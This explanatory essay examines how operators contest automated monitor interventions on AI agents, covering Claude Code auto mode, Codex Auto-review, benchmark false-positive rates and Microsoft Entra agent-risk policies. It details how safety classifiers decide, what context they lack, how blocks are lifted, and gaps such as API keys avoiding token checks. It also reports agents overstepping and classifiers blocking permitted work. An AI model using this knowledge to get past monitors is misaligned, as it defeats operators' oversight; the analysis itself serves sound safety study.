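# Contesting automated interventions on AI agents: review, reversal and recalibration

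## What an automated intervention is and what it means to contest one

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or calling online services, with limited human direction. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it. Agents work faster than people can follow, so other software monitors them and intervenes when their behaviour looks dangerous. An automated intervention is any action by this software that stops or limits an agent without a person deciding first. Contesting an intervention means asking for a review on the ground that it was wrong.

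Suppose an online shop uses an agent to install software updates. At 2 a.m., the agent has installed a new version on seventeen of forty servers when a risk monitor cancels its credentials, the digital keys that let it log in. The shop now runs two versions at once, and some orders fail. The operator reads the log at 8 a.m. and thinks the monitor was wrong, because the update was on the calendar and the agent did nothing else. The operator has two separate requests, to get the credentials back and to avoid the same trouble next month.

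### From a blocked action to a shutdown

The mildest intervention is a block on a single action. Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier (here, a model that sorts actions into allowed and forbidden) checks riskier actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, one wrong block leads only to a single retry, since the agent receives the refusal with a reason and usually finds another way. Repeated wrong blocks can lead to a shutdown. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the model and turns to a human, or ends the process if no human is available.

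Some automated interventions slow an agent down. OpenAI runs extra safety checks on some requests about cybersecurity or biology, and after a lot of risky-looking activity it may run them on every request an account sends to certain models, whatever the subject. An agent that makes hundreds of requests in one job may be delayed on each one.

The harm is harder to see when an intervention switches an agent to a weaker model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for developers, describes monitors that route suspicious traffic from the model GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. The agent keeps working but performs worse, and an operator who misses the notice may blame the agent for faults the switch caused.

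Revoking an agent's credential stops its work partway through, as at the shop. It also invalidates every credential derived from the revoked one, including those of sub-agents given parts of the job, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out. Where a full stop would cause significant loss, the paper proposes narrowing the agent's scope instead. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a "suspended" state between active and retired, so that revocation does not turn into deletion. A deleted record may be the evidence an operator needs to support a complaint.

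An account suspension affects everything on the account, not just the agent that triggered it. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *False positives and third-party abuse in ChatGPT/Codex enforcement*, one user worries about losing years of chats, code context and research notes to a mistaken restriction. The post doesn't report an actual loss, but it fairly describes what people keep in these accounts.

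An intervention can also shut the agent down. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the bank Barclays for supervising agents, gives the example of a trading agent that software stops halfway through its trades. This may leave the bank with unhedged positions, meaning bets whose offsetting trade never happened. The framework reserves termination for critical violations, after milder measures such as blocking new plans or withdrawing tools have failed. The order of severity is only rough, since blocking the one command that would have completed the shop's update could do more harm than a week's suspension of an agent nobody was using.

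### How a monitor reaches a decision

A typical monitor reduces what it observes to one number. It takes several signals, each a measurement of something that tends to go with trouble, and multiplies each by a weight, which is how much that signal counts. The sum is the risk score. If the score reaches the threshold, the software intervenes. For three signals *s* with weights *w* and a threshold θ:

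R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃, and the monitor intervenes if R ≥ θ.

Let the shop's monitor have a threshold of 70. On the night of the update it computed the following.

| Signal | Strength (0 to 1) | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity at an unusual hour | 1.0 | 20 | 20 |
| Reading many stored passwords | 0.8 | 50 | 40 |
| Connection from an unfamiliar address | 0.5 | 30 | 15 |
| Risk score | | | 75 |

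The score is 75, so the agent loses its credentials. Suppose the unfamiliar address belonged to a data centre that the shop had opened a week earlier, and the monitor's list was out of date. The third signal should then have been zero and the score 60, and the agent would have carried on. Or suppose the measurements were all correct, but deployment agents routinely read passwords, and a weight of 40 for that signal would have suited them better. The score would then have been 67, also below the threshold. An operator who says "the monitor was wrong" may mean that a measurement was wrong, that a weight was wrong, or that the threshold of 70 was too low.

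The weights are not always open to inspection. *Zero Trust Architecture*, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for networks in which no request is trusted by default, describes a decision procedure that uses data on the request, the requester, the device and current threats. The organisation may set the weight of each source itself, or the weighting may be a proprietary algorithm, in which case nobody outside the vendor can recalculate the result. (In NIST's score-based version, as SecurityWeek explains, reaching the required score gets a request access rather than blocking it.) Some monitors have no such weights. Claude Code's classifier is itself a language model that answers yes or no, so an operator who disagrees with it has no calculation to dispute and has to argue about the action itself.

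### Why most interventions can be wrong

A false positive is an intervention against harmless behaviour, and a false negative is harmful behaviour that the system lets through. Lowering the threshold for intervening reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and where to set it depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

It is tempting to think that if a monitor seldom errs, then most of its interventions must be right. This does not follow. Take 100,000 agent actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly stops only 1% of the rest. It catches 95 harmful actions. It also stops 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. It has judged about 99% of all actions correctly, and yet of its 1,094 interventions 999 are mistakes, or 91%. The harmless actions are so numerous that a small fraction of them swamps nearly all of the harmful ones.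 In general, if π is the share of behaviour that is harmful, TPR the share of harmful behaviour that the monitor catches and FPR the share of harmless behaviour that it stops, then

share of interventions that are right = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR).

Published tests tend to hide how many false alerts a detector would raise in practice, because they contain so many attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of software that looks for misbehaving agents, including agents that have picked up an attacker's instructions from something they read. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. The paper also estimates how one of its own detectors would perform if only 2% of sessions were under attack. This detector ranks an attacked session above a harmless one about 88% of the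 time, yet it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The detector is admittedly crude. If it catches about 80% of attacks, the rate its threshold aimed at, that ratio implies that it flags around a fifth of all harmless sessions. Its alerts would go to an analyst, who can ignore them, but if the same detector automatically cut off agents' credentials, it would stop about twelve harmless agents for each hijacked one.

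*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives an even clearer example. About 97% to 99% of a detector's flags were correct on a test set in which 87% of the runs had failed, but at realistic failure rates most flags would be false alarms. The paper recommends choosing the threshold by the number of alerts a team can handle. Wang and colleagues report almost no false positives for MI9, but that result needs the same caution because they generated their synthetic scenarios around violations.

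Anthropic measured the full classifier, a monitor in daily use, at 0.4% false positives on real traffic and 17% false negatives on 52 real cases of agents overstepping. At those rates, more than half of all blocks are wrong if fewer than about one action in 200 is dangerous. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that about 10% of session transcripts at one company contained a denial, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. That may be right, but at a 0.4% error rate, a session of 26 harmless actions has a one-in-ten chance of at least one wrong denial if the errors are independent. False positives alone could therefore account for the 10% figure, and someone would have to review the denials to find out whether they do.

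### Contestability

A system is contestable if people can challenge its decisions and have them reviewed and changed by a known route. The idea developed around decisions about people, such as loans and exam results, and its definition is vague. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed 65 submissions on Australia's AI ethics framework and found that the submitters agreed that contestability protects individuals but did not agree on what it is.

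Design research breaks the property down into five more concrete features of a system. The first is built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour, such as a second system, controlled by someone else, that checks the monitor's verdicts and sends disagreements to a person. The second is interactive control, which lets people correct or override a decision, or at least add missing context, such as the shop's maintenance calendar. The third is explanations, which must cover both how the software reached the decision and why the decision was a good one. The fourth is requests for human review, which are worth little unless the reviewer has information the monitor lacked and the power to change the result. The fifth is tools for scrutiny, such as documentation and performance records, which let affected people and outsiders examine the system apart from any single decision.

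*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition under which a challenge can target the current outcome or future decisions. It adds that people cannot challenge a system in real time if it acts faster than they can react. Most agents do, so the shop's operator could only have challenged the intervention afterwards. *Delegation Rights* (2026) accepts this delay when the risk is immediate and severe, and allows a temporary suspension before full review. When the risk is disputed or fixable, it would give the agent notice, a chance to fix the fault, an appeal and recertification.

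Little of this is visible in practice. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) reviewed 63 public papers and documents on agent systems and found that 37 clearly described monitoring records, but only one clearly described contestability. They studied challenges to what agents do rather than to what monitors do to agents, and companies may have procedures they do not publish.

### Challenge, override, exception and recalibration

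An operator who "appeals" may want different things. A challenge asserts that a particular intervention was wrong and asks for a review. If the reviewer agrees, the result is a reversal, which combines a finding of error with undoing the error's effects. An override only lets one blocked action go ahead. The shop's manager might issue a credential for one night without anyone deciding whether the monitor had made a mistake. An exception is a standing permission for a class of actions. For example, Claude Code's default rules exempt installing software packages already declared in a project's own list. Recalibration changes the monitor's weights or threshold, so it affects every agent under that monitor.

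Even if the shop obtained an override every night for a year, the weight on reading passwords would still be 50. A reversal does not change the weight either, unless someone passes the finding on to whoever sets it. Even then, challenges provide one-sided evidence about errors, because no operator complains about a false negative.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes contestability from recourse, which means accepting the decision as correct and finding out what to change to get a better one. OpenAI recommends recourse when it advises users to retry a request that was blocked even though it is allowed, this time with a narrower scope. Retrying may get the work done, but it doesn't correct the mistaken block.

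### How much evidence a challenge needs

The philosophers Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability narrowly, as providing information that someone can use to demand that a decision about them be revoked. Their definition uses a triggering standard, under which the information must show a serious enough possibility of error to warrant a review. They distinguish this from an overturn standard, which requires enough information to set the original decision aside.

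At the shop, the calendar entry would meet the triggering standard, although it explains the hour but not why the agent read the passwords. To meet the overturn standard, the operator might need logs showing that every password the agent read belonged to a server on the update list. A process that demanded those logs before opening a case would turn away many good complaints, because the complainant often does not hold the records. Huang and Grote note that the burden of detecting the error falls on the person complaining, while the institution may have reasons to keep it hidden. Base rates also matter. If nine in ten interventions are mistaken, an intervention is weak evidence against the agent, and it should not take much to start a review. Overturning should take more, since an attacker in control of a hijacked agent can also produce a plausible story.

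Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that should be enough to overturn a decision: an incorrect input, like the shop's out-of-date address list; disagreement about the case between equally well-supported models; and overruling evidence, which is a fact the system never considered that settles the matter. They also point out that a decision can follow correctly from the score and the threshold and still be wrong about the case. The monitor's three signals might all be accurate and the score of 75 correct, yet the agent might be harmless. Whoever set the threshold accepted that some such errors would occur, but that doesn't justify letting one stand once somebody has shown it to be an error.

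They think less of the explanations that software can most easily give, which are of the form "had the address been familiar, the score would have been 60". They think these show at most that the model errs somewhere near the case. That isn't enough to overturn a decision, though it might be enough to trigger a review.

### Who can bring a challenge

The operator is the obvious party to contest an intervention, since it answers for the agent and bears most of the consequences. The agent is usually the first to encounter the block. In Claude Code it also receives the reason, but it is instructed to find a safer path. People disagree about whether anyone should hear an objection from the agent.

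Third parties are in the weakest position. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if a business has not given each of its users a separate identifier, suspicious traffic may lead to a temporary loss of model access for the whole organisation. The other users then have a legitimate complaint but may not know where to take it. Shi and DiFranzo describe the same problem with agents' own actions, where the operator can have a complete technical record while the affected person has no notice, no identifier for the action and no way to get it corrected. Third parties may also want different outcomes. A customer whose order failed at the shop wants the agent back at work, whereas a customer whose password the agent really did leak would want it kept off. A review that hears only from the operator will miss both customers' accounts.

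## Blocked commands in coding agents: Claude Code and Codex

When software blocks a single command, the person best placed to object is often the user at the screen. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both use a second model to check the coding agent's riskier commands, and both give the user some way to get a blocked command through. Anthropic described its version, auto mode, in March 2026, and OpenAI released Auto-review a month later. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code, so a developer can run into these blocks without having turned it on.

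Suppose a developer at the online shop has been building a new returns page. She works on a branch, a separate line of changes in the shop's code repository, and has saved her work in six steps, called commits. She asks the agent to tidy up the commits on her branch and update the server. The agent merges the six commits into one on her laptop and then issues a force-push, a command that replaces the server's copy of the branch with the local copy. A force-push can erase a colleague's work, but nobody else has touched this branch, so the command is harmless and does what she wanted.

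### The force-push in Claude Code

Claude Code applies fixed rules first. The developer or her employer can list which commands always run, which need a person's approval and which never run. Reading files and editing files inside the project generally need no check. Most other actions, including shell commands such as the push, go to a two-stage classifier. The first stage gives only a yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags the command, the second stage reasons through the same material before deciding.

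That material consists of the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (apart from simple lookups) and the project's standing instructions. Anthropic leaves out the results of commands, and it also leaves out the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot use them to persuade the classifier. In the shop's case, the classifier has the developer's request and the force-push, but not the listing that shows her as the branch's only author. The second stage can therefore correct a hasty decision, but not one that depends on a missing fact. Developers can partly close this gap with a hook, a small program of their own that attaches a note to a command's result for the classifier to read. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and passes the answer to the classifier.

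The developer's request did not mention force-pushing, so the classifier blocks the command. The agent has been told not to evade the block, so it looks for a safer approach. It might put the tidied work on a new branch and leave the old one unchanged.

The agent now learns less about why an action was blocked than it did in March, when a denial came with a reason. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, the reason given in most sessions is now the fixed text "Blocked by classifier", because the classifier scores each action on an internal severity scale and writes no explanation. Some sessions use a classifier model that still writes a short one, but users cannot choose which model they get. The fixed text makes a block harder to contest, because the developer has to guess whether the problem was the force-push itself, the destination server or the wording of her request.

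After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user whether to approve the action, and auto mode resumes if the user approves. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks but not the session total, which runs until it reaches twenty. Users cannot change either limit.

Claude Code no longer ends the process when no user is there to ask. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it skips the blocked action and continues with the rest of the job. A few wrongly blocked commands therefore no longer stop a long overnight run, but the run may finish with parts of the job undone, and the operator finds out in the morning. If the classifier refuses a sandboxed command access to a network address during an unattended run, Claude Code reuses that refusal until the run ends, so one mistake can affect later commands too.

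### Which blocks an explicit request can lift

The classifier's rules contain two kinds of denial. A soft denial can be overridden by an exception the operator has written, or by a user message that directly and specifically describes the action the agent is about to take. Neither overrides a hard denial. Anthropic defines a specific request strictly. Asking the agent to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. Force-pushing falls under a soft denial, so the developer can make the second request, and the classifier should allow the command when the agent tries again.

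The built-in hard denial covers data exfiltration, which means sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Organisations can add their own hard denials. They can also list commands that must never run, which Claude Code refuses before the classifier runs, regardless of any request or exception.

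Requests can tighten the rules as well as loosen them. If the developer tells the agent not to push until she has reviewed the work, the classifier blocks pushes it would otherwise allow. It keeps blocking them until she lifts the restriction in a later message, even if the agent judges that she has finished her review. The restriction exists only in the conversation, and Claude Code may lose it when condensing a long session, so Anthropic recommends a written rule for any restriction that must hold.

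Allowing the force-push because the developer's request implied it, without making her name it, would spare her a retry. But that looser standard of consent would probably also let through more actions that other users never agreed to. In most of the missed dangerous actions that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that something the user had said authorised the action. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

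### How operators review denials and add exceptions

The developer can open a list of recent denials in Claude Code's permissions menu and mark one for retry. This overrides the denial rather than reversing it, and Claude Code then tells the agent that it may try that action again.

Claude Code's list of denied actions is a poor source of evidence. It shows the agent's description of each shell command, so the developer has to find the command itself in the transcript. It also omits actions that were denied because the classifier reached no verdict, which can happen when a separate safety check refuses the classifier's request. An operator can install a hook that captures the exact input of every action denied because the classifier judged it unsafe.

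Anthropic recommends different fixes depending on why a command was blocked. If the command needed a system that will be used again, the operator adds that system to the trusted environment. If it was a routine command that should run without review in future, she writes an exception. A one-off action needs only a clear request. By default, the classifier trusts the working folder and the servers already configured for its repository. It treats the company's own storage and internal websites as external until someone lists them. Anthropic says that adding the company's code host and main internal services resolves the most common false positives.

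These entries are written in ordinary English, not as patterns for a program to match. One of Anthropic's sample exceptions permits deployments to a staging area (a rehearsal copy of the live system) because it is isolated from production and resets every night. Trusting a system lets the agent send data to it but does not permit destructive commands against it. If auto mode has blocked several actions and the operator has listed nothing, Claude Code offers to draft the entries from the project's files and the commands of recent sessions. The operator must accept or discard the whole draft, but can edit it afterwards. Another command has a model criticise the operator's own rules and point out entries likely to cause false positives.

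The classifier ignores these entries when they are in the project's own settings files, since otherwise a downloaded repository could grant itself permissions. An organisation can distribute entries that its developers cannot delete, but a developer's personal exception can still override the organisation's soft denial. A company that wants a firm prohibition therefore has to use a hard denial or a command ban. Replacing a built-in list instead of adding to it discards all its default rules, so an operator trying to fix one false positive could switch off every built-in soft denial by mistake.

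### The force-push in Codex

Codex relies first on a sandbox, a set of limits the operating system places on what a command can reach. By default, according to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, commands can change files in the project and read most files on the machine, but they cannot use the network or change the folder that holds the repository's history. Commands that stay within these limits need no review. The developer's agent has to ask before it rewrites her commits and again before it contacts the server. Suppose it gets permission to rewrite the commits and then asks to force-push.

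With Auto-review switched on, the request goes to a second Codex agent that only decides whether the action should run. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says this reviewer receives a compact transcript with the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the exact action proposed. It does not receive the main agent's private reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, but rarely does. In the shop's case, the reviewer might have both the listing of the branch's authors, which is evidence, and the agent's unsupported claim that the branch belongs to the developer alone.

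Suppose the reviewer denies the push anyway because it might erase a colleague's work. Codex gives the main agent this reason and tells it not to pursue the same outcome by other means. The agent may continue with a materially safer alternative; otherwise, it must stop and ask the user. Codex treats a timed-out review differently from a denial, telling the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe.

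Here the developer can answer the denial, because she knows that no colleague has used the branch. She types `/approve`, which lists up to ten recent denials, and picks the force-push. Her approval covers one retry of that exact action in the same context, so it will not cover another force-push later that day. Codex records the approval in a marker that the reviewer can read, and the agent tries again. The reviewer then reviews the action again, and can still deny it if the policy does not let users overrule that class of denial.

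Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last fifty reviews, counted within a single turn (the agent's work on one user message). Any other result resets the count of consecutive denials. The two products treat long jobs differently. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a Claude Code session with only harmless actions reaches twenty blocks after about 5,000 checked actions on average. At that rate, a Codex turn would almost never reach ten denials in fifty reviews, however long it lasted.

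For lasting changes, OpenAI advises operators to adjust the sandbox before changing the reviewer's policy. If the agent keeps asking to write to a certain scratch folder or run a certain test command, the operator can permit only that, and the request no longer goes to the reviewer. Operators can also rewrite parts of the reviewer's policy, whose default text is public. A company's version overrides an individual's, which gives the company firmer control than Claude Code's soft denials do.

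### How often the reviewers block harmless actions

Anthropic measured auto mode's 0.4% false-positive rate on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls. If nearly all 10,000 were harmless, the first stage blocked about 850 by mistake, and the second stage cleared all but about 40 of them. Anthropic does not explain how it decided which calls were harmless, and with so few errors, a few dozen debatable labels would noticeably change the rate.

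The second stage also clears some actions that should have been blocked, which raises the miss rate from 6.6% after the first stage to 17%. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it, so the sample omits any overstepping that neither caught.

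Wrong blocks add up over a long job. If it contains 500 harmless calls and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block is

1 − (1 − 0.004)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87,

or about 87%, and the average number of wrong blocks is two. With the first stage alone the average would be more than forty.

The errors are probably not independent, however. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks context about the operator's systems. An agent that needs an unlisted server is wrongly blocked every time it tries to reach it. At the same average error rate, such clustering means that fewer than 87% of these jobs contain a wrong block, but that the affected jobs contain several. It also makes the three-in-a-row limit more useful. If errors were independent, the chance that three particular harmless calls in a row would all be blocked would be 0.004³, or about six in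 a hundred million, and the limit would hardly ever interrupt harmless work. With clustering, the limit brings in a person when one missing fact is causing repeated wrong blocks.

All these figures describe the classifier in March, when it ran on the model Sonnet 4.6. It now runs on Sonnet 5 by default, and Anthropic has relaxed old rules and added many new ones. Anthropic's August article gives new results on the dangerous actions that auto mode stops, but no new false-positive rate. I would not assume that the rate is still 0.4%, or guess whether it has risen or fallen, since the rule changes could have moved it either way.

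*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the use of auto-review inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted people under manual approval, but went to the reviewer instead, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

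The reviewer denied about 1% of the actions it reviewed and 0.07% of all actions. Neither number is a false-positive rate, because the illustration does not show how many of the seven denied actions were harmless. The four agents that carried on may have avoided real damage, or may have replaced a harmless command with a slower one.

In a separate test that comes closer to measuring the reviewer's false-positive rate, Trębacz and colleagues ran it on requests from March 2026 that OpenAI's staff had already approved. It approved 99.1% of them. If every request that a person approved was harmless, the false-positive rate was 0.9%. But Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts, and in its study of 1,053 paid testers, most people approved a plainly dangerous command. Some of the 0.9% may therefore be dangerous requests that the reviewer correctly refused.

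The 0.4% and 0.9% figures do not show that auto mode is more accurate than Codex's reviewer. Codex's sandbox filters out routine commands first, so the requests that reach its reviewer are harder to judge. Anthropic's 10,000 calls may include many commands that Codex would have run without review.

The miss rates are no easier to compare. Trębacz and colleagues found that, on synthetic cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of attempts to hijack the agent into running hostile code or leaking data. In one outside test of both products, Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts to hijack each agent through hostile content. Anthropic reports that none succeeded against its newest models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The difference reflects the underlying models at least as much as the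 reviewers. With all permission checks off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models, so auto mode had very few left to stop, whereas Auto-review brought GPT-5.6 Sol's rate down from 19.03%. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the result. The figures count only attacks, so they don't measure wrong blocks.

### Why an independent test found far more wrong blocks

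Outside researchers have measured auto mode's wrong blocks under much harder conditions. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 prompts whose purpose is clear but whose limits are not. The prompts ask an agent to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. For each of these four tasks, the researchers varied how explicit the request was, how many things it might affect and whether it concerned a low-risk or a high-risk system. The agent worked in isolated containers with stand-in tools, so its mistakes could do no damage.

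For each prompt, the researchers listed in advance the items the user had authorised the agent to change. A language model then compared each of the agent's 253 attempted changes with that list, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44. The classifier reviewed 160 of the changes and blocked 22 of the 69 safe ones, a false-positive rate of 31.9%. Auto mode let the other 93 changes through without a classifier check, and including the safe ones among them lowers the rate to 19.8%.

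Why is this so much higher than 0.4%? Base rates are not the reason, since a false-positive rate counts only harmless actions. What differs is the kind of harmless action. On an ordinary day most of an agent's harmless calls look like nothing else. In AmPermBench, every item that the agent may touch sits beside similar items that it must leave alone, such as a colleague's job with nearly the same name. If *a* is the share of harmless actions that are ambiguous in this way, then

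overall rate = *a* × rate on ambiguous actions + (1 − *a*) × rate on routine actions.

Suppose that the classifier blocks 31.9% of ambiguous harmless actions and never blocks a routine one. Its overall rate would be 0.4% if one harmless action in eighty were ambiguous, so both measurements could be right. An operator whose agents mostly work on shared production systems should expect a rate higher than 0.4%. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their rates directly with Anthropic's.

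The classifier also lacks information it needs for these tasks. To determine whether a job belongs to the user, it would need the list of jobs and their owners, but auto mode withholds that kind of command output. Ji and colleagues suspect that it relies instead on rough cues, such as whether a command affects many items at once. It also wrongly blocked a larger share of safe changes on high-risk systems (34.8%) than on low-risk ones (9.2%). Service restarts accounted for 13 of the 22 wrong blocks.

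Some of the 22 may not be errors by Anthropic's own standard. In its vaguest prompts, AmPermBench treats a remark that an old job "could use attention" as permission to cancel that job. Anthropic instructs its classifier to read "can we fix this?" as a question and to treat whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised. The benchmark therefore counts a block on such a prompt as a false positive, even though the block is correct under Anthropic's rules. Measuring the classifier more accurately will not settle this disagreement, because it is about what the user permitted.

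Retries inflate the count further. When auto mode blocked a command that covered several services, the agent often tried again with one service at a time, and each new block counted as another false positive. If auto mode blocks a command to restart three authorised services and then blocks the three separate attempts, one misunderstanding counts as four errors. With only 69 safe changes in the denominator, a few such episodes can noticeably change the rate. The researchers ran each prompt once, with one model, in April 2026. The result suggests that wrong blocks are common on ambiguous work, but I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figure of 31.9%.

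Strictness did not add much safety on these tasks either. The classifier let through 64 of the 91 unsafe changes it reviewed. Agents completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks, a difference of four tasks in 128. Most of the gain came from service restarts, the group that also had most of the wrong blocks. Ji and colleagues suggest that the software might ask for confirmation of risky but authorised operations instead of refusing them. A user who was present could then settle a doubtful case in a few seconds.

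### Whether an override is a review, and who learns from it

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence before the reviewer | User's messages, most tool calls, project instructions | User's messages, agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and outputs |
| Reason given | Usually a fixed phrase | A written rationale |
| Limit on denials | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |
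| Override | User permits a retry | User permits one retry, which the reviewer checks again |
| Lasting correction | Trusted systems and exceptions | Sandbox limits, command rules, reviewer's policy |

Codex's reviewer is more likely to recognise a harmless command because it can read the output that proves the command harmless. But it also reads more text that could mislead it, and Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled it into approving commands the user hadn't approved. When Anthropic gave its classifier the agent's messages and the command outputs, the classifier did worse on the overeager cases. When Anthropic withheld those and the user's messages, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Neither company has published a test of how command outputs alone affect false positives, which would help the developer with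 her force-push.

Neither override is an independent review. In Claude Code, the developer can mark a denial for retry without anyone else examining whether the block was wrong. In Codex, the same reviewer assesses the action again under the same policy, with the developer's approval as the only new evidence. This second review decides whether the action may run now, not whether the earlier denial was a mistake. If the retry succeeds, the record contains a denial and an approval, and a person who reads it later cannot tell whether the reviewer erred or the developer knowingly accepted a risk.

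A careless Claude Code user can approve a command that was rightly blocked. A Codex user can be refused twice even when they know more than the reviewer, and OpenAI describes no further appeal. Codex's second check seems to me worth the annoyance for a force-push, since a mistaken one may destroy a colleague's work. It seems excessive for a refused test run, where OpenAI's advice to widen the sandbox slightly makes more sense than repeated approvals.

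The developer can change the rules for herself, and her company can change them for all its staff, but other companies with the same problem will still run into the same block. The company that wrote the defaults has to learn about her case before it can correct them for everyone. Claude Code has a feedback command for reporting false positives, and Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI monitors user overrides and the commands that most often come up for review.

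Claude Code's default rules change between versions. Before version 2.1.203, it blocked every direct push to a repository's main branch. Since version 2.1.211, it has allowed ordinary pushes to any branch of the working repository, except branches whose names mark them as deployment targets. It still checks what each push contains. Operators who kept the built-in rules alongside their own received the change automatically. Anthropic does not say whether complaints prompted the change.

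Overrides and complaints will show the companies only some of the wrong blocks. When an agent responds to a wrong block by finding another acceptable route, the user has little reason to override the block or complain. In OpenAI's illustration, the agent found another route after four of the seven denials, and someone at OpenAI would have to review those four to learn whether they were mistakes.

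## Agents cut off from company systems: Microsoft Entra's risk reports

A user of Claude Code or Codex who disagrees with a block can often try to lift it immediately. An agent that works unattended inside a company can lose access to many systems at once, and then depends on an administrator who may know nothing about its job. This can happen in Microsoft Entra, which controls who can sign in to an organisation's systems. Entra can give an agent an identity separate from those of its users, and its ID Protection component monitors that identity for signs that an attacker has taken it over.

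Suppose the online shop has a reporting agent with its own Entra identity. Every night it reads sales figures from three systems. On the first of each month it also collects data from sixty supplier and warehouse systems for a managers' report. According to Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities*, the agent typically needs a separate access token, a temporary digital pass, for each system. Its sign-ins therefore jump from three on an ordinary night to sixty-three on the first of the month.

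### How an agent gets a risk level

ID Protection establishes a baseline of the agent's normal activity and looks for anomalies. Microsoft lists four detections that concern the agent's sign-ins and access. Each can have a harmless cause, and the last column gives examples from the shop.

| Detection | What triggers it | A harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | The agent tries to reach something it doesn't usually use | The shop has a new supplier |
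| Sign-in spike | The agent signs in more often than usual | The monthly report is due |
| Failed access attempt | The agent tries and fails to reach something it has no permission for | Someone withdrew a permission but left the task in the agent's instructions |
| Sign-in by risky user | The agent signs in on behalf of a person whose own account looks compromised | The person signed in from an unusual place on holiday |

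ID Protection also flags an agent whose activity matches attack patterns known to Microsoft, or one that an administrator has reported as compromised. The resulting risk level is low, medium or high, and Microsoft's *Target agent identities in Conditional Access policies* describes it as the likelihood that the agent is compromised. Microsoft does not publish how it combines the detections, how far back the baseline goes or what risk level a sign-in spike leads to by itself, so the shop's administrator cannot recalculate the level.

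### How a risk level becomes a block

A high risk level blocks an agent only when a policy in Conditional Access, Entra's system of if-then rules for access requests, requires it. According to *Conditional Access for Agent Identities in Microsoft Entra* (Farooque, 2026), when an agent requests a token, Entra identifies the agent, looks for policies that cover it, checks its risk level if a policy depends on it, and issues or refuses the token. Policies for people can require more proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, but agents cannot supply this, so policies for agent identities can only block access.

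Microsoft provides a ready-made policy that blocks high-risk agents from all resources. The policy can run in report-only mode, in which Entra records what it would have done but blocks nothing. If the administrator leaves it in that mode, Microsoft eventually switches it on. In August 2026, Microsoft shortened the usual minimum report-only period from 45 days to 30, and the notice it gives before switching the policy on from 28 days to 14, according to *Managed Policies* (2026), a record of changes to its documentation.

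A thirty-day trial can miss a monthly job. For example, a policy that reached the shop on 2 January could take effect on 1 February, before the trial had covered a monthly report. The administrator can turn the policy off or exclude particular agents from it, but she would have to know in advance that the report might cause trouble.

A blocked agent that already has a valid token may keep working for a while, because Entra applies the policy only when the agent requests a token, typically after the old one expires or a critical event forces a new check. This possible delay conflicts with Farooque's claim that refusing tokens halts a compromised agent immediately. An agent that enters a system with an API key, a fixed password that Entra does not issue, avoids the check altogether.

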